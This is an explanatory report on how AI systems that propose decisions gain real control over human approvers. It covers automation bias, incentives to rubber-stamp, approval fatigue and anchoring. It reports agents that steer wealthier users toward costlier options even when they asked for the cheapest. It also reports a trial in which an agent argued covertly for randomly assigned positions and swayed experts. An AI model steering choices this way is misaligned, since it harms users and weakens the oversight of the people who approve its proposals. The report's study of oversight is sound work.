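# How Decisions Pass from Human Approvers to the AI Systems That Propose Them

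## Who decides when an AI proposes and a person signs

Many organisations now use AI systems to prepare decisions that a person must approve before they take effect. For example, a bank's software scores a loan application and a credit officer signs it off, or a hiring tool ranks candidates and a recruiter confirms the shortlist. In this report, the AI system is the proposer and the person is the approver. The rules usually name the approver as the one who decides, but that doesn't establish how much the approver controls the outcome. Economists, psychologists and engineers studied this question long before offices used AI, in cases where the proposer was a human subordinate or a cockpit instrument.

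The question has become more pressing as more firms use AI. The share of firms using it rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD figures cited by the company executive Tony Bader in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). Bader argues that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. His article is an opinion piece with no measurements of its own, but the older research makes his point more precise.

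### The steps inside one decision

Suppose a café owner asks a bank for a £40,000 loan. The bank's system collects her account history and credit records, turns them into a risk score and compares the score with the bank's cut-offs. It then recommends that the credit officer lend her £25,000 at a higher rate. The officer reads a half-page summary and clicks to approve, and the payment system releases the money.

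That decision had five steps: gathering the evidence, choosing the options, recommending one of them, approving it and carrying it out. The officer performed only the approval. Neither a loan of the full £40,000 nor a request for another six months of accounts came up, and the officer saw only the records the system had retrieved.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide what machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Approval is not one of the four functions, so a bank could automate nearly all of the work and still require a signature.

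*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, also attaches authority to particular actions, so one party may have permission to recommend, another to approve, and another to stop the work. Whoever controls which alternatives reach the approver can shape the result without any right of approval. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, places the start of authority even earlier, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. When someone at the bank or its software supplier chose what would count as creditworthiness, they settled part of the café owner's case before she applied.

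### Formal and real authority

The standard terms, formal and real authority, come from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior holds formal authority, and a subordinate looks for projects and suggests one. Neither knows at first which projects are good. The superior investigates and learns everything about them with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by making more effort, but effort is a burden to them.

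An informed superior picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate suggested. If she has learned nothing and the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because it is on average worth more to her than doing nothing or choosing blindly among projects, at least one of which would do serious damage. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − E)e.

If a superior is informed 60% of the time and a subordinate 50% of the time, the subordinate's share of decisions is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. That share rises to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, if the superior is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 95%. The superior has the same right to refuse in both cases.

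The model also shows why a superior scrutinizes a better-informed subordinate less. Let B be her profit from her favourite project, α the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, and e the probability that he is informed. If she learns nothing, she still expects αeB, so becoming informed gains her (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.9, that gain falls from 0.55B when e is 0.5 to 0.145B when e is 0.95, roughly a quarter as much. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior also investigates less when she has many subordinates or an urgent decision to make. If she trusts the subordinate's aims enough and time is short, she approves without checking.

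In one variant of the model, an uninformed superior keeps some power if she knows that a harmful project is among the candidates. She can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules it out. For example, a credit officer who cannot rebuild a risk score can still refuse to sign until she has seen the bank statements.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The superior and the subordinate search privately and independently, and each learns either everything or nothing. Their interests overlap enough for the superior to prefer the subordinate's project to no project. A subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends inaction.

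The last assumption fits software badly. A scoring system typically returns a score for every application, even those it has almost no useful data on, so an approver who accepts everything also accepts its guesses. Independence is also doubtful. An officer who knows the café only through the system's summary has not investigated it in the model's sense, however carefully she reads the summary.

AI systems also differ from human subordinates in their motives. Aghion and Tirole give two main reasons for handing formal authority to a subordinate: he will search harder if nobody can overrule him, and he will be more willing to take the job. Neither reason applies to software, so the case for delegating to it has to rest on accuracy, speed or cost. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) also holds that an AI agent has no interest of its own in accumulating authority. On that account, the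 gap between formal right and actual control is between the approver and the people who design and configure the agent. This fits a credit scorecard, whose cut-offs a risk team explicitly chose, better than a large trained model, whose builders do not choose each of its tendencies. In either case, the proposer's real authority belongs partly to people the approver may never meet.

### Automation bias

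In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior defers because she knows she is uninformed. Psychologists have documented that people also follow a machine when better evidence is in front of them, which the model leaves out. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. The idea came out of aviation research in the 1990s, much of it by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with NASA's Ames Research Center.

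Skitka's report to NASA from that period, *Automation*, described two resulting errors. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. An officer at the bank makes a commission error when she approves a loan based on a score that the accounts in the file contradict, and an omission error when she overlooks a forged invoice because no fraud alert appeared.

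In one of the report's experiments, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and responded to 100 events. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave instructions that contradicted the instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

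The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, guessing that it flagged about 81% of events when it flagged 94%, so excessive trust in the machine does not neatly explain why they followed it. They also gave more correct responses with the aid (88.67 in 100) than without it (83.68), which shows that a system that proposes decisions can introduce a new kind of mistake and still reduce the total number.

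In another study, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine shut it off, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

Those studies are old, and the aids they tested were primitive. More recently, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 quantitative studies from the preceding decade, with 19,774 participants in all. It found the bias among experts as well as novices, though professional experience gave the most consistent protection. A few studies found no sign of it. In one of these, participants followed the AI's advice selectively, when it matched their existing stereotypes about the people they were assessing. That result shows a weakness in the most common measure of the bias, agreement with wrong advice. An approver who agrees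 with a wrong proposal may have deferred to the machine or may have already leaned that way, and only a comparison with unaided judgement can distinguish the two.

Recent experiments have also found this bias outside medicine and aviation. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that performance on face-matching tests fell steeply whenever the AI's prediction was wrong, though participants faced no consequences for errors and so had little reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people must answer for the result.

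A modern form of omission error is taking a missing alert or a low-risk score as positive reassurance, which *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical software, lists among its mechanisms. It is less certain whether fluent text from generative models makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but cites no study that tested it directly.

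### Why frequent agreement proves little

An approver is rubber-stamping if they would be almost as likely to approve a wrong or different proposal. A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because a careful approver would also approve most proposals from a good proposer.

The economic model shows why an approval rate is weak evidence of who decides. Suppose that a superior and her subordinate, once both know the facts, want the same project 90% of the time, and that she approves whatever is proposed when she is uninformed. If she is informed 60% of the time, she rejects 6% of proposals and approves 94%. If she is informed 10% of the time, she rejects 1% and approves 99%. The approval rates differ by only five points, even though she judges most proposals for herself in the first case and approves nine in ten without knowing the facts in the second. If the two always wanted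 the same project, she would approve everything in both cases.

Refusals can also be rare because the approver is powerful. Aghion and Tirole warn that counts of how often superiors overrule their subordinates must allow for the proposals that subordinates never make because they know they would be refused. Similarly, if a bank tuned its scoring system on its officers' past refusals, the system would stop proposing what the officers would refuse. Some superiors also knowingly let a proposal pass and intervene only when it matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because these superiors know enough to step in.

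These cases differ in what the approver does when the proposal is wrong, or when the same file arrives with a different recommendation. Would the credit officer have refused the loan if the system had misread the café's turnover? Would she have signed for £40,000 if the screen had proposed that amount? *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* uses a similar criterion for good reliance on AI, namely whether reliance changes with the quality of the recommendation. An organisation can measure how often approvers reject wrong proposals and how often their decisions change when the same file carries a different recommendation.

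How much the person signing decides can vary with the type of case. A loan officer may catch every gross error and still follow the system on every close call, where either answer is defensible. She then has real authority over gross errors but very little over borderline files, which may be most of what a lender has to decide.

An approver needs certain powers to pass either test, though someone who has them may never use them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or escalate it.

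### Drift, open delegation and the refusal of good advice

Authority drift is the gradual growth of the proposer's real authority while the rules stay the same and formal authority remains with the approver. As the caseload grows and the system improves, the officer looks into fewer files, and the proposer's share rises from something like the model's 20% towards its 86%.

Under open delegation, the organisation changes the rule. The bank announces that the system will grant loans below £25,000 and that no officer will sign them. It then knows it needs another safeguard, such as an audit of past loans, and no officer answers for files she never judged. A bank that has drifted into delegation, by contrast, still relies on a check that may have stopped working. Aghion and Tirole describe one intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate goes ahead without prior approval and the superior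 can halt the project later, but halting it is burdensome enough that she does so only when the stakes justify it.

Small changes in procedure can shift real authority while leaving formal authority unchanged. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces. In the first, staff can question an AI's recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the second, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them. Adding a compulsory comment box to the refusal screen would by itself move a bank some way from the first arrangement towards the second.

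Drift can have good results. Ji, borrowing from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, describes drifting as entering a future through inertia, circumstance or procedural momentum. Ji is writing about major life choices and adds that a life entered this way may turn out well. The same point applies to bank lending. If the scoring system judges risk better than the officers do, the bank may lend more wisely as their scrutiny fades, even though no one weighed the change.

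Approvers can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring an AI whose proposals are worth considering. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* surveys experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when its forecasts were better than the human alternative. They were less reluctant when given a little control over the algorithm. In other experiments, by contrast, people gave algorithmic advice substantial weight, especially if they were not experts. Both responses vary across tasks, so a high refusal rate is as hard to interpret as a low one. A credit officer who rejected one in ten recommendations at random would really be deciding those cases, but the bank would be worse off.

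## Why approvers stop checking and rarely refuse

A credit officer who signs without reading the file may be making a sensible choice. Checking takes time, a good system's proposals are nearly always right, and refusing one makes trouble for her. Her employer can still lose badly, because it bears more of the damage than she does when a wrong proposal goes through. A small model shows where their interests differ.

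### When checking pays

Suppose the proposer is wrong with probability ε. The approver can sign at once or check first. A check takes effort c and finds an error, if there is one, with probability d. It also leads her to reject a good proposal with probability f. If she approves a wrong proposal, she suffers a loss L through an awkward meeting, a poor appraisal or hours of clearing up. If she refuses, she suffers a loss R even when she is right, because she has to explain herself and find another answer.

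If she signs everything, she loses εL per proposal on average. If she checks, she pays c every time. When the proposal is wrong, she also pays R with probability d and L with probability 1 − d. When it is good, she pays R with probability f. Checking is therefore cheaper for her when

εd(L − R) > c + (1 − ε)fR.

The left side is the loss she avoids by catching errors, and the right side is what she loses by checking, including the good proposals she wrongly rejects.

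As an invented example, suppose a check finds 60% of errors and takes 2 units of effort, which might be minutes of the officer's time. She loses 100 units for a wrong approval and 10 for a refusal, and she rejects 2% of the good proposals she checks.

| Proposer's error rate | Trouble avoided | Price of checking | Does she check? | Errors let through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.40 | 2.18 | Yes | 4% | 92.2% |
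| 5% | 2.70 | 2.19 | Yes | 2% | 95.1% |
| 4% | 2.16 | 2.19 | No | 4% | 100% |
| 2% | 1.08 | 2.20 | No | 2% | 100% |

The approver stops checking once the proposer's error rate falls below about 4.1%. When that rate falls from 10% to 2%, the errors she lets through still fall from 4% of all proposals to 2%, even though she no longer checks. Better results are therefore no evidence that she is still checking. If she had kept checking, the errors let through would have fallen to 0.8%.

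More errors can also get through while the proposer is improving. When its error rate falls from 5% to 4%, the errors let through double because approvers stop checking.

Now suppose that the employer loses 1,000 units from each wrong approval, with everything else the same. In 1,000 proposals at a 2% error rate, 20 are wrong, and checking would catch 12. Catching them is worth 11,880 units to the employer and 1,080 to the approver, while checking takes about 2,200. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the employer at error rates above roughly 0.4%. Between 0.4% and 4.1%, the employer relies on a check that its own staff have no reason to make.

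### Paying people to look for rare errors

An employer could try to close that gap by making approvers bear more of the loss, or by paying them for accuracy. This becomes expensive as the proposer improves. For the officer to check, her own loss from a wrong approval would have to rise from 100 units to about 193 at a 2% error rate, and to about 1,840 at 0.2%.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In the paper's model, workers choose how much effort to put into correcting an AI's answers, and the employer sees only whether the final answers are right. If pay rises by a fixed sum per correct answer, and workers care only about expected pay and effort, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. More elaborate schemes may slow that growth, but if they depend only on accuracy, the required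 pay still rises without limit.

The business-school researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier found a special case of this, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing such costs may rationally drop human oversight and accept occasional failures. It may also delay adopting a better system, or choose a less reliable one that keeps its staff engaged.

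Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus for catching seeded errors, which are wrong proposals that the employer plants among the real ones. The incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. In the worked example, if 3% of the files were seeded errors, the error rate the officer faces would rise from 2% to nearly 5%. Checking would be worth her effort again, provided that she lost as much by missing a planted error as by missing a real one.

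### Do people behave this way?

Experiments support the general direction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking an AI's output when checking took less effort (a lower c) or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable (a higher L).

Dell'Acqua's field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the effect of the proposer's accuracy. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an OECD skills survey, so he knew each candidate's real score. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others had one that was right about 75% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and those who made more accurate assessments earned a larger bonus.

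The recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application and were less likely to pick the AI's choice automatically. They also did better on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on effort. In a critique in *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates that the recruiters' raw share of correct decisions was about 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the stronger one. He also notes that the descriptions they read of the two systems differed in several points of wording besides the accuracy figure, so it is unclear what the recruiters were responding to.

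Collins's other objection, which matters more for anyone designing a review, is that the stronger AI alone would have scored 85%, so its users would have done better by accepting everything it proposed. They made less effort than the other group and still overrode it too often. More checking helps only if the approver can tell good proposals from bad ones, and on this task the recruiters often couldn't.

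### Mistaken beliefs about the error rate

An approver acts on what she believes the error rate is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a checker who chooses how long to search for errors. In its example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix if caught and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. Checking then saves time on average as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

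As the AI improves towards that level, a well-informed checker shortens her search, and the share of all drafts that go out with an error stays at about 0.85%. Further improvements reduce the errors only once she has stopped checking altogether. In the officer's case, by contrast, the check has a fixed length and the results can change abruptly.

In Lijo's model, trusting the AI too much can waste more time than trusting it too little. Suppose the AI is wrong more than 8.5% of the time and a checker thinks it ten times more reliable than it is. She finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but the organisation loses 33.5 minutes overall. A checker who thinks the AI ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about 7 minutes.

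Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. An AI checked nine figures in each AI-drafted brief against company filings. When he told it the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This shows that a reviewer with explicit costs can respond as the model predicts, but it isn't evidence about human approvers.

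An approver who stops checking also stops learning how good the proposer is. The credit officer would need 73 thorough audits in a row without an error to establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below her break-even point of 4.1%. Five hundred approvals she hadn't read would give her no evidence about the error rate. If a software update then raised it back to 10%, checking would be worthwhile again, but she would have no way of knowing that.

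### Attention fails even when people try

So far, each check has caught 60% of errors, however rare they were. Research on attention suggests that people's catch rate, the share of wrong proposals they stop, falls as errors become rarer.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Citing earlier research on vigilance, she argued that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Engineers who relied on operators to watch for rare faults had therefore given them a job that people cannot do.

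Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in automating a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asking the operator to judge whether the machine is doing it well. If the machine weighs more factors than the operator can follow, or works too fast, the operator can judge only whether its answer looks acceptable. The credit officer with her half-page summary is in much the same position. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, and researchers have since raised the same concern about doctors.

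Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people watch an automated system while doing other work. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and switched between a low and a high share every ten minutes for the others.

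After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

The checking model explains only part of this. Checking takes more effort when people have other work, which fits the result that the problem disappeared when they had nothing else to do. But the group with constant reliability included people whose routine was consistently poor, and under the model they had good reason to keep checking. Steady behaviour itself seems to dull attention. Most approvers in offices have other work and a steady proposer. Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands also catch fewer dangerous ones as a session goes on.

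Psychologists have found a related effect in visual search. People looking for a target among distracting objects miss it more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are often even rarer in real inspections. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Training does not remove the effect, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

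When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there and want stronger evidence before they report a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Wanting stronger evidence before refusing is partly reasonable. When the credit officer's system is wrong 10% of the time, 77% of the proposals that fail her check are actually wrong. When the system is wrong 2% of the time, only 38% are, so she should trust the same suspicion less. Looking at less of the file is more dangerous, because she may never form the suspicion.

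The effect has also been hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Rewards help somewhat, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity affected performance more than reward did. An employer who raises the approver's stake may therefore gain less vigilance than the arithmetic implies.

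These experiments used pictures, and checking a loan file or a contract also takes reasoning, so the exact figures may not carry over. If the overall pattern does, good proposers are harder to check than poor ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are very costly, argues that this can make verification more expensive as accuracy improves. If the officer's catch rate fell from 60% to 30% at a 2% error rate, the employer would still gain 5.9 units from a check that costs 2.2, but the officer would gain only 0.5.

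### More proposals than anyone can read

Even a willing and alert approver can check only 240 proposals in a 40-hour week if a proper check takes ten minutes. If she receives 2,400 a week, she must sign or hold up nine in ten unread. If she signs the unread proposals and chooses which ones to check at random, catching 60% of the errors in the proposals she reads means catching only 6% of errors overall.

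*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reports that by August 2026 AI agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour the company's employees worked. In its research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, assuming a speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary by the software engineer Hochstein (2026), gives the results by department. A week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, so someone who did nothing but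 read for a 40-hour week would get through less than a tenth of it.

Careful checking takes the approver's time and also keeps agents waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. One employee described constant pressure to move as fast as possible.

These figures come from one company, which sells the agents it describes and whose staff are unusually keen users of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), citing a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing ahead of the company's expected stock-market listing. Reading time is also only a rough guide to the work of review, because much of what an agent writes never needs a human reader, and a page that does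 may take far longer to verify than to read.

Output that nobody reads can still be good. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that people deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. The engineers did not adopt agents at random, as the study acknowledges, and people reverse only the mistakes they notice. Still, the finding is consistent with the bottom row of the table, where results are good and review adds nothing.

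Harm can still increase when the error rate falls, if volume grows enough. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The same could happen at the credit officer's bank. If the bank checks all of 1,000 proposals with a 10% error rate, 40 of the 100 errors get through. If it checks none of 3,000 proposals with a 2% error rate, all 60 errors get through.

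Agents add to the volume of requests by asking for permission as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Each careful check also delays the task these users want to finish with the agent's help.

### What makes refusing expensive

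Employers often discourage refusals without intending to, commonly by setting a target for files completed per day. Checking a file takes time, and refusing it leaves it open. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief. One spends 34 minutes on it and corrects two wrong figures. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. A manager who measures only time will think the second analyst far more productive, and whoever later finds the two wrong figures will have to deal with them.

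Paperwork has a similar effect if only refusals require it. In the worked example, the system is wrong 10% of the time, and the officer checks its proposals when the burden of refusing one is 10 units. She stops checking once that burden exceeds about 51 units, although the system is still wrong just as often. A long form, a call to a supervisor and a complaint from the applicant might be enough to raise the burden that far.

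A high penalty for refusing can also lead an approver to sign a proposal she suspects is wrong. At a 2% error rate, a proposal that fails her check has a 38% chance of being wrong, so she loses 38 units on average by approving it. She refuses if the penalty for refusing is 10 units and signs if it is 50. Her employer sees an approval whether the proposal passed her check or failed it and she signed anyway.

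*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If both take the same effort, the paperwork no longer favours approval, but the requirement may not make people think. Bainbridge doubted a similar remedy, making operators keep a log of readings, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

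### Who takes the blame

The approver's own loss from a wrong approval depends on whether anyone traces the damage back to her. The café's loan may go bad two years later, when the officer has moved to another branch. If someone asks, she can say that she followed the system. If she had overridden it and been wrong, she alone would have been responsible. A liability rule that protects people who follow the system and exposes those who depart from it therefore discourages checking both by lowering L and by raising R.

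Blame can also fall too heavily on the approver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that users of AI agents may similarly become "liability sponges" when companies rely on them for safety without giving them the authority or resources to supervise.

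In the model, heavy blame makes an approver more careful only if checking works, because her gain from checking depends on L multiplied by the chance of finding an error. Suppose she sees so little of the evidence that her check finds only 5% of errors. At a 2% error rate, she would have to bear a loss of more than 2,200 units before checking was worthwhile. Blaming her gives the employer someone to hold responsible but adds very little protection. Fear of blame cannot make up for a lack of the four things that Data & Society says effective oversight requires: knowledge of what the system can do, sight of what it is doing, control over it, and intervention in time.

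Holding people accountable has improved their performance when they can check, at least in the laboratory. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions less often, than other students did. They had reliable instruments to compare with the aid, so extra care could make a difference.

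Holding people accountable for other parts of the job, such as speed, did not bring the same improvement. This is a warning for workplaces that set approvers a daily quota, because a quota holds approvers accountable for speed.

The method also failed in an earlier simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, where telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their errors. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people check, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel responsible.

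## How a proposal shapes the answer before anyone reviews it

Suppose the credit officer has a light caseload and every reason to be careful, and reads each file from start to finish. The scoring system may still have largely determined her decisions, because before she opened the first file, it had selected the applications she would get, chosen what the summary would mention and entered a figure in the approval box.

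### Which cases and options arrive

If the bank's system automatically declines applications it rates as weak and sends the officer the rest, she can stop a bad loan but can't approve a good customer the system turned away, because she never sees that application. The bank's repayment records don't reveal the mistake either, because they can't show whether someone who never got a loan would have repaid it.

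The same thing happens within a file. If the system evaluated and rejected lending the café owner the full £40,000 with a guarantor, the officer doesn't see that option or the reason for rejecting it.

Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, measured this kind of selection in personal AI agents, which book or buy things on a user's behalf. In 325,000 experiments, 13 agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users whose emails and profiles they could read. Eight of the agents systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for poorer users who made the same request, and some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest. Hiding the financial details in the profile largely removed the difference, but hiding other details left it unchanged or increased it. The experiments tested only what the agents chose, so they don't show how many users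 would have accepted those choices. But a user shown a plausible flight at a plausible price would need to know what the agent had offered a poorer user to notice the steering.

### Which evidence the summary keeps

The officer's half-page summary may condense two hundred pages of accounts. Suppose it reports that the café's turnover fell in the spring but omits the roadworks that closed the street. She can check the turnover claim by looking up one figure, but to discover the omission she would have to read the accounts herself, which the summary was supposed to spare her. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, describes the same burden for researchers, who still need to check whether an AI's literature review overlooked conflicting evidence.

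In statistical work, a summary can mislead even if every number in it is right. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) models an AI coding agent as a selection process that takes a prompt and a dataset, looks at the data and then decides which analysis to report. Each analysis may be valid by itself, but choosing among them after seeing the data can make the reported result misleading.

Suppose a programme has no effect, and an agent tries ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident. If it reports the most striking one, the chance of a false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The approver sees only that analysis, which appears to carry a 5% risk. According to the paper, one advantage of machines here is that researchers can replay an agent's selection but not a person's.

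### Defaults and first answers

A default is what happens if the approver changes nothing. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan. Many of them kept the preset contribution rate and fund, a combination that very few employees hired before the change had picked when they had to choose for themselves.

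A loan screen with £25,000 already filled in may similarly sway a loan officer toward that amount. It also makes the bank's records less informative, because an officer who considered several amounts and chose £25,000 leaves the same entry as one who clicked straight through.

Clearing the box and making the officer type a figure would not solve the problem if she had already seen the system's number. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen, in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65.

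Expertise offers limited protection against a proposal's influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, relied on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

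Once the credit officer has seen the proposed £25,000, she can no longer find out what she would have offered without it. The proposal may also influence her before she thinks about an amount. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, which reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, argues that early advice can direct attention to particular cues and so change how a person understands the problem. In the experiment, judging the case before seeing the advice gave some protection against being misled.

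Generative systems also influence the reviewer by giving reasons for their answers. An officer who had no firm view of the café now has three sensible arguments for £25,000. She is competent to judge each of them, but she never reads the three sensible ones that the same system could have produced for £40,000.

### A trial in which a coin chose the advice

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin randomly assigned an AI agent to argue for one side or the other, then compared what people decided. This let them observe how the agent's argument affected the decision, which approvers normally cannot see.

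The study recruited 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it, and had set a threshold of about a 3–4% increase in productivity from the service.

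The analysts faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with the two options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust productivity levels for other differences | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
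| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms |
| How to weight farms | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For every participant and every decision, a coin flip that participants didn't know about set which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told it to argue for that option. The instructions also required the agent to be honest, so it could not falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

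On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper also expresses this as a flip rate, the difference between the share of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it and the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. That difference was 72 percentage points, which is consistent with 86% choosing the option in the first case and 14% in the second.

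When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, according to Cornelißen (2026), *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German account of the trial. The paper estimates the effect of the agent's lean on switching at 53 points. In 77% of decisions, though, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

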